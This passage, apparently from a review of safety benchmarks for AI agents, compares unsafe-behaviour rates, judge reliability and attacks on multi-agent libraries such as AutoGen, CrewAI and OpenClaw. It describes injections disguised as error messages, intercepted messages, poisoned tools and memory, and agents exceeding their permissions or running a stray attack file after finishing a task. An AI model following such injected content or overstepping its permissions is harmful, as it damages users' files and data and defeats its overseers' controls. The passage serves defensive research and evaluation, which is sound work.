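| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.7% | 49.1% | 29.6% | 29.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 40.3% | 51.2% | 30.6% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5 | 34.8% | 52.6% | 34.3% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.3% | 62.2% | 33.5% | 17.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.9% | 62.8% | 32.1% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 65.8% | 36.2% | 17.9% |
| o3-mini | 43.3% | 72.7% | 41.3% | 18.3% |

The GPT-5 figure for exposed runs is 34.3% divided by 65.2%, the share of runs that reached exposure. The first three models are too close to rank with a sample of this size, but the gap between Claude Sonnet 4 and o3-mini remains clear even with the wider confidence intervals.

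The judge found far more unsafe runs than the checker did for the five older models, but almost the same number for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. Perhaps the newer models more often finish what they start, so fewer of their harmful attempts stop short of doing damage.

The two methods flagged the same number of runs, but not all the same ones. In 9.0% of all Claude Sonnet 4 runs, the checker found damage but the judge had labelled the run safe. Adding these to the 29.6% that the judge flagged gives at least 38.6% of runs flagged by either method. Either method alone would have missed nearly a quarter of these.

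The 2025 version also breaks the results down by intent. Of the five models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had the lowest rate of unsafe behavior when the user was openly malicious (29.9% of exposed runs) and the highest when nobody had bad intentions (85.7%). It would therefore have ranked as the safest model on a benchmark made up only of malicious requests. Vijayvargiya and Wang suggest that training a model to refuse harmful requests does little when the request is harmless and the danger lies in the context. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), from the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea, built a joint evaluation entirely around harmless requests, with 12 tasks in which an agent might leak data while doing ordinary work.

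Browser tasks had the highest unsafe rates, between 60% and 75% depending on the model. Rates for messaging tasks ranged from 45% to 70%. For tasks with files and code, the rate was 55.6% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 71.8% for GPT-4o and 73.8% for o3-mini. One of these tasks asks the agent to run a script that supposedly adds a calendar event but deletes files. Only Claude Sonnet 3.7 inspected the script first.

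Vijayvargiya and Wang think that long web pages and login problems distract agents from the danger. This is plausible, but the breakdown does not test it, because browser tasks contain different hazards from file tasks and the unsafe rates for browser tasks cover only the runs that got past the websites' obstacles. A proper test would put the same malicious instruction on a web page in one condition and in a local file in the other.

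### Runs that never met the hazard

The unsafe rate over all runs is the product of two numbers:

unsafe rate over all runs = share of runs exposed × unsafe rate among exposed runs

For Claude Sonnet 4, the rate over all runs is 60.3% × 49.06%, or about 30%. This rate estimates how often the agent, with its present faults, causes harm on these tasks. The rate among exposed runs, those that reach the hazard, is closer to what most people mean by a model's safety. DeepSeek-R1 causes harm in 32.1% of all runs, compared with 30.6% for Claude Sonnet 3.7. This gap is small because nearly half of DeepSeek-R1's runs failed before the hazard. Among exposed runs, its rate is more than 11 points higher than Claude Sonnet 3.7's.

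Suppose someone gives Claude Sonnet 4 a better browser tool, so that only 10% of runs fail early. If the model behaves as before whenever it meets a hazard, the unsafe rate over all runs rises to 90% × 49.06%, or about 44%. The agent has become more dangerous on these tasks because it reaches hazards more often, but someone who looked only at this rate could easily conclude that the model had become less careful.

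The 44% estimate is based on the assumption that the newly exposed runs resemble the old ones. The newly exposed runs make up 29.7% of all runs, so the total unsafe rate could be anywhere from 29.6%, if the agent behaved safely in all of them, to 59.3%, if it behaved safely in none. Since browser tasks had the highest unsafe rates, the true figure might well be above 44%.

A real upgrade had a smaller effect on ability. In *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers*, Soni, Li and colleagues (2025) gave OpenHands a browser that shows the model screenshots as well as text. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both versions, the share of TheAgentCompany tasks completed rose from 26.29% to 30.86%. They also added web search, a better file viewer and regular planning prompts, which may explain some of the gain. Completing a task is different from reaching a hazard, but if exposure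 in OpenAgentSafety rose by the same 4.6 points, Claude Sonnet 3.7's unsafe rate over all runs would rise from 30.6% to 32.9%. That increase is larger than the gap between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1.

Failed runs continued to complicate comparisons in 2026. Kothamasu and colleagues reran 99 of the OpenAgentSafety tasks, all with malicious users, on three newer models. The attack success rate was 58.6% for GPT-5-mini and 30.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but 40.4% of Haiku's runs ended in technical failure, compared with 17.2% of GPT-5-mini's. Without those runs, the rates are about 71% and 51%, a smaller gap. This correction is approximate because a technical failure can also happen after exposure.

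Other benchmarks count differently, so their percentages are not comparable with these. *SafePro* (2026), which also uses OpenHands, reports unsafe runs as a share of all tasks and by default stops the agent after 25 turns. In TheAgentCompany, capable models needed about 27 turns on average. On tasks of that length, a 25-turn limit would end many runs early and might make the agent look safer.

### Checking the judge against people

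To check the judge's reliability, the team had two experts label a random sample of 100 GPT-4o trajectories. The experts agreed with each other 94% of the time. The team also tried a second judge, a small Qwen model trained as a judge for another benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench.

| Who labelled the runs | Safe | Unsafe | Failed before exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.7% | 35.9% | 42.4% |
| Trained Qwen judge | 18.5% | 81.5% | no such label |
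| People | 7.6% | 71.7% | 20.7% |

GPT-4.1 labelled the trajectories badly, disagreeing with the human label on 39.1% of them. It found half as many unsafe runs as people did and reported twice as many early failures. It often mislabelled runs as failures because of error messages. It also missed agents that carried out a harmful request without ever agreeing to it. Vijayvargiya and Wang conclude that their failure rates are probably too high and that their unsafe rates are lower bounds.

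The correction is large for GPT-4o. People judged 90.4% of the exposed runs in the sample unsafe, while the published rate, based on GPT-4.1's labels, is 65.8%. The browser calculation also needs adjusting, because some of the 39.7% of Claude Sonnet 4 runs counted as early failures had probably reached the hazard. The rate over all runs would then start above 30%, and a better browser would raise it by less, since it cannot expose an agent to a hazard the agent has already met.

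Nobody can make this correction for the other six models, because the human labels cover only GPT-4o. If GPT-4.1 makes more mistakes on some models' trajectories than on others, the models' order in the results table could also change.

Adding more judges would help with only some errors. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) reports averages over four LLM judges, which reduces the effect of any one judge's quirks. Averaging would not remove a mistake that all the judges share. Both judges in the OpenAgentSafety check, for example, labelled far too many runs safe.

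LLM judges can do better than GPT-4.1 did here. *OS-Harm*, a benchmark for agents that operate desktop programs, reports F1 scores of 0.76 and 0.79 for its judge against human labels. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score, where 1 is perfect, so unlike OpenAgentSafety's comparison of each label, it doesn't show whether the judge makes agents look safer or more dangerous than they are.

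### A checklist for judging such a test

- How many runs of each model reached the hazard, and how did the researchers decide? A log entry showing that the agent opened the malicious file is better evidence than a judge's impression.
- What happens to a run that does harm and then crashes? *LPS-Bench* (2026) excludes a technical failure only if nothing the agent did beforehand justifies an unsafe verdict. Without a rule like this, an agent could delete a database, crash and disappear from the results.
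- Do the checker's and the judge's results appear separately, with the number of runs that only one of them flagged?
- Did people label a sample of runs from every model without seeing the judge's verdicts? Two annotators did their labelling blind in this way for LPS-Bench.
- Does the test include harmless requests? In *SABER* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had unsafe rates near zero on most of the safety benchmarks, but it complied with only 32.2% of the requests in XSTest, a set designed to expose excessive refusal. An agent that refuses nearly everything will pass a test made up only of hazards.
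- Could the agent have finished the job safely? AURA-Eval includes matched scenarios with and without a safe way to do what the user asked. Frontier models acted unsafely in 5.4% to 7.4% of cases with a safe route and in 26.8% to 40.0% without one, so the mix of scenarios can change the overall score a great deal.
- How many seed tasks are there, and do the confidence intervals allow for variants of the same seed?
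- Does the paper name the exact version of the scaffold, the turn limit and the model that plays the simulated people?
- Do the released tasks carry the labels that the paper's analysis uses? OpenAgentSafety's did not include intent, so Kothamasu and colleagues had to read every task description and assign the labels again.

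## Testing the security of multi-agent libraries

When several agents share a job, an attacker can exploit the messages between them, which a single-agent system does not have. A hostile web page may mislead the agent that reads it, and that agent then reports to another, which may have permission to run code.

If such an attack works in AutoGen, the fault may lie in AutoGen's own code, in the default team it supplies, or in dividing work among agents. A fault in the code should disappear when the same team runs in another library. A fault in the defaults should disappear when the developer changes a setting, such as which agent may run code. A fault in dividing work among agents should recur across libraries but not in a single agent with the same tools. None of the three main attack studies makes all these comparisons.

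### How the libraries arrange their agents

AutoGen provides components that developers can arrange into different multi-agent systems. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, tested three of AutoGen's ready-made teams. In Magentic-One, an orchestrator plans the work, chooses which agent acts next and records progress in a ledger. Selector also chooses the next agent during the run, but it has no ledger. In Round Robin, the agents act in a fixed order and no agent directs the others. AutoGen also supports handoffs, in which one agent transfers the conversation directly to another.

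CrewAI, a library made by a company, can run its agents in sequence or under a manager that delegates subtasks and collects the results. MetaGPT passes work through five roles in order, ending with a test engineer. ChatDev divides the job into phases and has agents discuss the work within each one. CAMEL's basic team is a pair of agents.

| Arrangement | Who speaks to whom | What an agent sees | Who checks messages |
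|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One or Selector | The orchestrator calls on each specialist | Part of the other agents' history | The orchestrator judges progress, not where a report came from |
| AutoGen, Round Robin | Each agent follows the previous one | Part of the other agents' history | Nobody in particular |
| AutoGen, handoffs | Any agent can pass control to a colleague | The whole conversation | The agent that receives control |
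| CrewAI with a manager | Specialists speak only to the manager | Often the manager's summary of the task | The manager |
| MetaGPT, software company | Each role passes its work to the next | The previous role's output | Nobody, though a test engineer comes last |
| CAMEL, pair | The two agents speak to each other | Their whole conversation | The instructing agent, which responds to each answer |
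| ChatDev | Agents discuss within a phase, and phases pass on results | The discussion in the current phase | The discussion partner, guided by a set goal and output |

The libraries also differ in which agents can run code. AutoGen's default team has one agent that writes code and another that runs it. MetaGPT also offers the Data Interpreter, a separate system that runs code in a notebook. In CrewAI, the developer decides which agents get a code tool. The published attack on CAMEL and ChatDev does not require agents to run code, because it counts as successful once the unwanted text or code appears in the output.

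Each arrangement has its own weak point. An orchestrator decides which agent acts next based on a specialist's report and may never read the hostile web page, so a false report can bring in an agent that would otherwise have had nothing to do with the page. With handoffs, a misled agent can pass control to a more powerful agent without going through the orchestrator. In MetaGPT's pipeline, one altered document can affect every later step. An attacker who controls what one of CAMEL's two agents reads can influence half the conversation. In ChatDev, the most useful targets are the agents in the coding phase.

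### Hostile content that redirects a whole team

Triedman and colleagues asked whether content read by one agent could make the whole team run an attacker's program. They distinguish an agent's results from the information the team uses for coordination, such as error messages and progress reports. Their hostile content imitates an error message. The agent that reads it passes it on as its own report, and the team turns to the agent that can run code to solve the apparent problem. Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning that an outsider has tricked it into misusing its legitimate permissions. The attack is a form of indirect prompt injection that targets the choice of which agent acts next.

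They selected well-known open-source systems that needed little set-up and could work with both local files and the web on a user's behalf. They excluded simulations, purely conversational systems and libraries that require a lot of customization. This is a sensible way to demonstrate a danger, but it favours the systems most exposed to it, since all three read untrusted material and run code. The rates are therefore weak evidence about a team that only exchanges text, such as CAMEL's pair of agents.

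The group changed the defaults only enough to make the systems run. In the main test, the hostile content was on a web page. Each combination of team and model had 60 runs, which varied the error message and the wording of the user's request. To score runs safely, they modified the code-running agent to write a unique string and stop when it was about to run the attacker's program. They also tried using GPT-4o-mini to judge the logs, but it missed too many successful attacks.

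| Team | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Older injection attacks | Direct request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% | 0% | 26% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% | not tested | 1% |
| AutoGen, Round Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% | 1% | 6% |
| CrewAI, default | 62% | 43% | did not run | did not run | 0% | 0% |
| MetaGPT, Data Interpreter | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% | 0% | 50% |

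The last two columns are baselines, averaged over models except in CrewAI, where they cover only GPT-4o. In one, the page contained one of three known injection texts; in the other, the user asked the system directly to take the harmful action. GPT-4o never complied with a direct request, and the two Gemini models accounted for 61 of the 67 cases in which a system did. A third baseline used harmless files and pages, which the systems read successfully in 86% to 100% of runs, so few attacks can have failed because the agent never reached the content.

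The paper incorrectly lists AutoGen's overall averages for the web attack as 58%, 64% and 58%. These figures match its model-by-model results for local files. The web results in the table average 67%, 70% and 77%.

The attack worked in all three libraries, so a bug in one of them cannot explain these results. Round Robin has no orchestrator and did no better, so the orchestrator is not the only weak point. But the success rates depend heavily on details within a library. MetaGPT's rate fell to 3% when the hostile content was in a local file. In CrewAI, the local-file attack succeeded in 68% to 70% of runs with GPT-4o as the manager, whichever of the two OpenAI models the specialists used. With GPT-4o-mini as the manager, it succeeded in 30% to 48% of runs. Triedman and colleagues think the more capable manager carries out a multi-step attack more reliably.

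The default settings are probably part of the problem, because the default teams include an agent that runs code at another agent's request. The group did not test whether a person's approval or a separate check would have stopped the attack. A container would protect the rest of the computer but not the data inside the container. In CrewAI with GPT-4o, a variant of the attack that stole user data succeeded in 27% of runs when it came from the web and 37% when it came from local files.

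The evidence for a flaw in multi-agent design is weaker, because the study did not include a single agent with the same web, file and code tools. Triedman and colleagues mention an earlier attack that used similar inputs against a single agent, Anthropic's Computer Use. Their best evidence for a problem specific to teams comes from individual trajectories. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the harmful program, but the file-reading agent wrote one with a warning not to run it, and the code-running agent ran it.

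In another AutoGen run, the user asked about a harmless file. The agents finished the task, then explored the folder, found an attack file left there for a different test, and ran it. Each run should therefore have its own container with only one hazard in it.

### Messages altered between agents

He, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, assumed a more powerful attacker, an outsider who could intercept the messages to one agent and send it instructions. A language model writes these instructions and adjusts them as the conversation develops. An outsider could intercept messages this way if the agents run on different servers and communicate over a network. If the agents all run in one program on one machine, someone who can change the messages can probably change the agents as well, so the attack adds little to what they can already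 do.

All agents, including the attacker's, used GPT-4o. On MetaGPT and ChatDev, the attacker's goal was to get an unwanted function into the finished software. The attack on MetaGPT succeeded in 75.7% to 100% of cases, depending on the victim and the set of programming tasks. In ChatDev, the result depended on the victim's role:

| Victim in ChatDev | Success over three task sets |
|---|---|
| Chief product officer | 0% |
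| Chief executive | 0% |
| Chief technology officer | 45.4% to 55.9% |
| Programmer | 60.1% to 69.3% |

He et al. attribute the difference to how the two systems pass on work. MetaGPT is a simple chain with nothing to monitor or correct messages. ChatDev prescribes a goal and an output for each phase, which limits what an agent can pass on. Its technology officer and programmer are still vulnerable because they take part in the coding phase.

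The explanation is plausible. Like ChatDev's chief executive, MetaGPT's product manager does not write code, yet attacks through that role succeeded at least 90.4% of the time, so distance from the code alone probably does not explain why the attack on ChatDev failed. But the group did not test the explanation by removing ChatDev's phase rules, and they tried only one goal on ChatDev. An attack meant to make the system refuse all work might succeed through the chief executive, because a refusal does not have to end up in the code.

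To study the arrangement of agents separately, the group built the same structures in both AutoGen and CAMEL. In AutoGen, an attack meant to change answers to biology questions succeeded 93.1% of the time in a chain of three agents, but only 43.9% in an open discussion where all three could talk to each other. The victim's position mattered about as much as the arrangement, since the rate in the open discussion rose to 95.3% when the attacker targeted the third speaker instead of the second. The library mattered less, since on one set of programming problems the attack on a chain succeeded 95.2% of the time in AutoGen and 97.6% in CAMEL.

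Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, also found that linear chains were fragile, though they measured work quality rather than security. They made one agent in each of six systems produce errors. Performance fell by 23.7% in the linear systems, which included MetaGPT, by 10.5% in the flat ones, which included CAMEL, and by 5.5% in the hierarchical ones. Each category had only two systems, whose roles and prompts also differed, so structure may not account for all of the difference.

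Their repairs suggest that developers can add the missing check. They instructed agents to challenge incoming messages and added an inspector to correct errors. In the two weaker systems they chose for this test, one of them CAMEL, the combination recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance. An attacker could be harder to stop than a faulty agent, because an attacker can also try to persuade the inspector. In one of He and colleagues' AutoGen tests, more persuasive instructions raised the attack's success rate from 19.5% to 40.7%.

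### AutoGen compared with CrewAI

In *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI*, Nguyen and Husain (2025) compared the two libraries directly. They built the same student information system in each, with seven agents, fictional student records and a Python tool that every agent could use inside a container. They tried 13 attacks with five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Grok 2 and Nova Pro. In most of the attacks, the user made the harmful request, so the study provides less evidence about hostile web pages than Triedman and colleagues' does.

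AutoGen rejected 34 of 65 attacks (52.3%), and CrewAI rejected 20 of 65 (30.8%). Nguyen and Husain attribute the gap to architecture. Their AutoGen system used handoffs, and they argue that each handoff gives the model another chance to refuse and that a specialist with the full conversation can recognize an attack more easily. In their CrewAI system, a manager delegated the tasks and may have left out the suspicious parts when summarizing them.

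The sample is too small to support much of this. A 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about 5 to 38 percentage points even if all the cases were independent, which they are not, because the same 13 attacks recur with every model. Grok 2 and Nova Pro together account for 10 of the 14 extra rejections in AutoGen, while Gemini and GPT-4o account for one each.

Seven of the 13 attacks try to make the agents reveal the other agents, their instructions or their tools. These seven account for nine of AutoGen's 14 extra rejections, so its advantage is mainly in keeping its set-up private. An attack also counts as "rejected" if the agents looped without making progress or claimed they lacked the ability, so some rejections may be capability failures rather than caution.

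Triedman and colleagues' results do not support ranking AutoGen as more secure in general. With GPT-4o-mini, their web attack succeeded in 43% of CrewAI runs and 88% to 100% of AutoGen runs. With GPT-4o, it succeeded in 62% of CrewAI runs and 58% to 73% of AutoGen runs. Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, had earlier run identical configurations in both libraries and found, according to Nguyen and Husain, that most of the risks did not depend on the library.

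A fairer comparison of AutoGen and CrewAI would use the same arrangement of agents in both. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) does this for teams with a central orchestrator and teams that work in sequence. It tests ten models on 300 attack cases and 100 harmless tasks. The attacks include injected instructions, single saboteurs and groups of colluding agents. Researchers can therefore compare two arrangements within AutoGen and then check whether the same difference appears in CrewAI.

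Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, ran a much larger comparison, though mostly with single agents. They hid hostile instructions mainly in tool descriptions and tested 18 models in 12 set-ups. Nine of the set-ups, including CrewAI and a baseline that called the model without a library, had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. Rates by model ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Nova Pro, which had rejected the most attacks in Nguyen and Husain's study. The choice of library still mattered for some models. Llama 4 Maverick's rates differed by up to 36.5 percentage points across the same nine set-ups.

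AG2, a community-run offshoot of AutoGen, had a rate of only 4.6%. Shaikh and Montaruli traced this to the way AG2 executes tools. The models still requested the harmful call, but AG2 rarely completed it. A developer who replaced the tool-execution code would probably lose the protection. The result does not apply to Microsoft's AutoGen, which is now a separate project. When Shaikh and Montaruli reported a related problem in AutoGen, Microsoft replied that its documentation describes the servers that supply such tools as trusted. On that view, the developer who connects an untrusted server is at fault.

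### HarnessAudit: violations without an attacker

Agents can also overstep their permissions while doing ordinary work. HarnessAudit, by Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), checks the whole trajectory for this, because a system can return a correct answer after opening records it was not allowed to access.

They define a harness, or scaffold, as a policy-constrained execution system:

H = (A, T, R, Π, Φ, Σ)

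A is the set of acting agents, T the tools and R the resources, such as files and customer records. The permission policy Π determines which agent may use which tools and resources, and the information-flow policy Φ determines what agents may tell each other. Σ is the coordination protocol, which covers delegating tasks, confirming actions and checking results. Given a user's goal G and a starting environment D₀, the system produces a trajectory τ and a final output y. This H is broader than the H in Bisconti and colleagues' triple because it includes the models and the resources.

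The audit has three layers. Boundary compliance covers violations of the two policies. Execution fidelity measures whether the agents completed the task through valid steps. System stability measures how well the agents cope with injected instructions, ambiguous goals and tool errors. A rule-based checker assesses the first layer, and GPT-5.4 judges much of the other two.

The benchmark has 210 tasks in eight fields, including finance, healthcare and software engineering, and each task begins with a harmless request. In the multi-agent form, a coordinator receives the request and delegates work to specialists. This form has an average of 4.6 roles per task. In the single-agent form, one agent does everything. Most tasks use simulated services backed by a database, while the software tasks use real files.

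For each task, annotators divide the tools into required, unnecessary and forbidden ones for every role. An unnecessary call costs 0.15 points and a forbidden one 0.30, starting from 1 and stopping at 0. An agent team that makes two unnecessary calls and one forbidden call to ordinary tools scores 1 − (2 × 0.15 + 0.30) = 0.40 for tool use. Resource access and information flow have separate scores, and the average of all three is the compliance score. The overall score multiplies this average by a weighted sum of the other results:

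overall = compliance × (0.70 × completion + 0.15 × valid actions + 0.15 × stability)

A team that finishes every task while ignoring its permissions will therefore score badly.

Liu and colleagues tested ten configurations: seven models in OpenClaw, two in Claude Code and one in Codex. The agents worked in teams coordinated by Claw-Team, a library from HKUDS. The tests did not include AutoGen, CrewAI, MetaGPT, CAMEL or ChatDev. Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenClaw had the best overall score, 0.41. The paper's text gives the best score as 0.32, which does not match its results table or its formula. The average compliance scores across the ten configurations were 0.57 for tool use, 0.58 for information flow and 0.32 for resource access.

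Liu and colleagues conclude that agents tend to choose reasonable tools but apply them to the wrong records. The resource access score does not quite measure this, because it counts calls to record-handling tools that the role did not need or was not supposed to use. Using a permitted tool on the wrong record counts towards execution fidelity instead. Record-handling tools also make up about two-thirds of the permission entries, and the score subtracts points for each violation without adjusting for the number of opportunities. Resource access would therefore probably score lower even if agents were equally careful with every kind of tool.

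The comparison between single agents and teams bears most directly on multi-agent design:

| Compliance score | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tools | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Resource access | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Keeping sensitive information from colleagues | does not apply | 0.58 |
| Contacting only permitted colleagues | does not apply | 0.84 |

The team scores do not match any of the ten main configurations, so they are useful only for comparison with the single agent. Liu and colleagues conclude that coordination amplifies violations. Teams did commit more violations, but part of the increase may come from how the benchmark counts them. Teams take more steps, and every extra violation lowers the score. Dividing a job into roles also creates new rules to break. A single agent may open a customer's payment record when it needs to, but in a team it can be a violation for the coordinator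 to open the record instead of the payment specialist. Reporting violations per action, or giving the single agent the same number of steps, would show how much of the gap remains.

Permission violations also depend partly on how the system is configured. The definition describes a harness that constrains its agents, but the benchmark keeps its detailed rules hidden and applies them only after the run. Agents see their roles and tools, and can call tools that the rules forbid. A developer who knew the rules could remove those tools from the role, which would prevent this kind of violation whatever the model did.

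Leaks between agents are harder to prevent this way. In most information-flow violations, an agent sent sensitive information, such as a customer's identity number, to a permitted recipient. The agents have to exchange messages to do the job, so a developer cannot just close the channel. The content of each message has to be checked because the work is divided among agents with different permissions.

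## Checking which risks a scaffold leaves out

A safety test can find only the harms that its scaffold makes possible. If an agent keeps no memory between runs, the test cannot show whether a false memory would mislead it in a later run. Nor can the test show whether other agents could deceive it if it works alone.

These omissions matter because a model that handles one risk well may handle another badly. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models on four benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an unsafe score of 6% on AgentHarm, a set of harmful requests, but 45% on ODCV-Bench, where breaking a rule helps the agent meet a performance target. Llama 4 Maverick had the worst score on InjecAgent, which tests indirect prompt injection, at 42%, but only one model did better than its 16% on ODCV-Bench.

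Most academic groups use scaffolds they can get for free, so one scaffold's omissions could become a whole field's.

### Which risks went with which scaffolds

| Scaffold | Risks often tested on it | What it made cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Coding scaffolds, such as OpenHands | Destructive commands, unsafe or malicious code | Running code in a disposable container and inspecting the files afterwards |
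| Browser agents | Harmful requests, instructions hidden in web pages | Using copies of websites whose text the researcher controls |
| Multi-agent libraries, such as AutoGen and CAMEL | Altered messages, rogue agents | Rewriting one message or one agent's prompt |
| OpenClaw | Malicious skills, poisoned memory | Planting text that the agent loads in later sessions |

#### Coding scaffolds

Chatbot tests usually check only whether the model refuses to write malicious code. A coding scaffold can also show whether the code works. In *Breaking the Code*, Saha, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave agents an empty folder, a folder with one unfinished malicious file, or a malicious project of several files with one function missing. In the empty folder, the agents complied with 61% of the requests, but only 27% of the requests led to malicious code that ran to the end.

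Saha and colleagues chose OpenHands because it was easy to extend and they could see failures in its logs. For example, some models refused at first and then did the work in a later planning step. The group also built its checker on OpenHands, as a second agent that could read files and run commands but not edit anything. Both uses would have taken far longer with a scaffold written from scratch.

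The group restricted the agents' network access, which is sensible when agents are writing malware, but it means the test provides little evidence of whether stolen data would have reached anyone.

#### Browser agents

Once a researcher has a local copy of a website, an injection test may need only a hostile comment on a page, and a misuse test only a harmful request. Judging the result is harder. Li and colleagues report that in WASP, a prompt injection benchmark for web agents, attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases. WASP's creators call the remaining protection largely "security by incompetence", because agents often started on the attacker's goal but could not finish it.

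Researchers can use browser agents to study risks other than prompt injection, though injection is one of the easiest tests to add. Some browser tests, such as ST-WebAgentBench, have no attacker. It adds rules to ordinary web tasks, such as a requirement to get the user's consent. On average, the rate at which agents completed tasks without breaking the rules was less than two-thirds of their overall completion rate.

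#### Multi-agent libraries

In AutoGen or CAMEL, researchers can edit the code that every message passes through, and a paragraph of text defines each agent's character. PsySafe, a benchmark that Li and colleagues describe, adds "dark" personality traits to that text for one or more agents. It ran on CAMEL, AutoGen, MetaGPT and AutoGPT, all with GPT-3.5. In the strongest version of the attack, dangerous behaviour appeared in 98% to 100% of runs, even when the task was safe.

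These libraries also make it easy to compare a team with a single agent, but few studies do. SafeAgents is one exception. On a set of risky coding tasks, attacks succeeded 62.5% of the time against a single agent and 83.7% against a team with a central coordinator.

Li and colleagues found nine benchmarks mainly about multi-agent risks. All nine gave the agents a restricted set of tools, and none let a team act freely in a container or on a live system, which makes real damage harder to study.

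#### OpenClaw

OpenClaw added a public market for extensions and a memory that the agent writes and reloads. Most university scaffolds lacked both. OpenClaw's extensions, called skills, are mostly written instructions that the model interprets when it needs them, though they can include programs. Pirch and colleagues report that more than a million are available. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) cites a Cisco analysis of about 31,000 agent skills, 26% of which had at least one vulnerability. Researchers can therefore study real extensions instead of inventing their own.

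The agent's identity and standing instructions are in ordinary text files, so an experimenter can plant a sentence, start a new session and see what changes. *From Assistant to Double Agent* (2026) includes attacks that edit the agent's memory. Without a defence, edits to long-term memory succeeded 60.4% to 71.5% of the time, depending on the model. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) examines the runs that OpenClaw starts in the background without a new request from the user. A scaffold that acts only when someone gives it a task has no such runs.

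### Reading the coverage tables

Many benchmark papers contain a table of earlier work with ticks for what each benchmark covers. Three of these tables help show what researchers left out, but they need careful reading.

Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessRisk*, divide the work of a scaffold into six phases and check nine earlier benchmarks against them. Three of the nine date from 2024 or early 2025, and six from 2026, after OpenClaw's release. Splitting their ticks by date gives this:

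| Phase | Example of a failure | Older benchmarks (of 3) | 2026 benchmarks (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | A set-up guide persuades the agent to weaken a security setting | 1 | 0 |
| Extension | The agent installs a malicious skill | 0 | 1 |
| Runtime operation | An email redirects the agent | 3 | 6 |
| Persistent state | A false rule enters long-term memory | 1 | 3 |
| External actions | The agent makes an unauthorized payment | 3 | 6 |
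| Incident recovery | The agent leaves a stolen password valid after a break-in | 0 | 0 |

Configuration was the weakest phase in all three scaffolds that Bai and colleagues tested, so at least one of the neglected phases was worth testing.

HarnessAudit's table lists eleven earlier benchmarks and marks none of them as multi-agent, but it omits TAMAS and AgentLeak, two multi-agent benchmarks that the paper cites in its related work. AgentLeak had made a similar argument for looking beyond the final answer, since checking only the output would have missed 41.7% of its privacy violations. The table also doesn't credit AgentDojo with testing stability under disturbances, although AgentDojo tests little besides indirect prompt injection, which is one of the disturbances HarnessAudit uses.

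OpenAgentSafety includes a table of 24 earlier works and marks nine of them as using real tools. At least three of the nine (AdvWeb, SafeArena and ST-WebAgentBench) test web agents, and another, RedCode, tests agents that run code. This fits the pairing of scaffolds with risks, because the real tools that open scaffolds already supplied were browsers and command lines. But nine out of 24 is a poor estimate of how common real tools were in agent research, since some of the 24 works had no need for them. SALAD-Bench and WildTeaming test chatbots, and R-Judge tests whether a model can spot risks in records of completed agent interactions.

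Authors draw such tables to show what is new in their own work. They choose the rows and columns, and in all three tables their own benchmark is the only one with every feature. A benchmark can also get a tick for a feature it only partly covers. Bai and colleagues credit Agent Security Bench, one of the older benchmarks, with testing persistent state. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives it only partial credit, because the benchmark counts successful memory attacks without measuring whether the false memory carries over between sessions.

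Reviews that are not promoting a new benchmark are a useful check. Chen and colleagues reviewed 50 papers, most of them on agent security. Seventeen dealt with untrusted content reaching the agent, and only two with the supply chain of extensions and registries. None of the ten benchmarks in their review tested recovery. Only two of those ten are also in HarnessRisk's table, so together the two papers checked 17 different benchmarks and found no test of recovery in any. The recovery gap is therefore real, while the multi-agent gap in HarnessAudit's table mostly reflects which benchmarks Liu and colleagues listed.

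### Did the scaffolds decide the topics?

The best evidence that they did is how quickly research on OpenClaw appeared. The program came out on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. By February 2026, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had published *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)*, and *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) was already reviewing several studies of OpenClaw and Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *Trojan's Whisper* (2026) appeared in March with a benchmark that imitates a developer's computer, including login keys and command histories. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) followed in April, and HarnessAudit and at least two other benchmarks in May. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) came out in July, and *ZoneClaw* (2026), a defence against persistent memory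 attacks, in October.

Without OpenClaw, so many groups probably would not have studied background runs or agent-written memory files in those months. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) states that the appearance of OpenClaw and Moltbook led to a series of papers.

Researchers may have studied OpenClaw because it was available or because it was famous, and the timing fits fame slightly better. Anyone could download the code in November, but the first wave of papers came within weeks of OpenClaw becoming widely known in late January, around the launch of Moltbook. This is weak evidence, since experiments take time and the November version was less developed. Still, Hu and colleagues give public attention as their reason, describing a gap between what people expected of the agent and the risks of running it.

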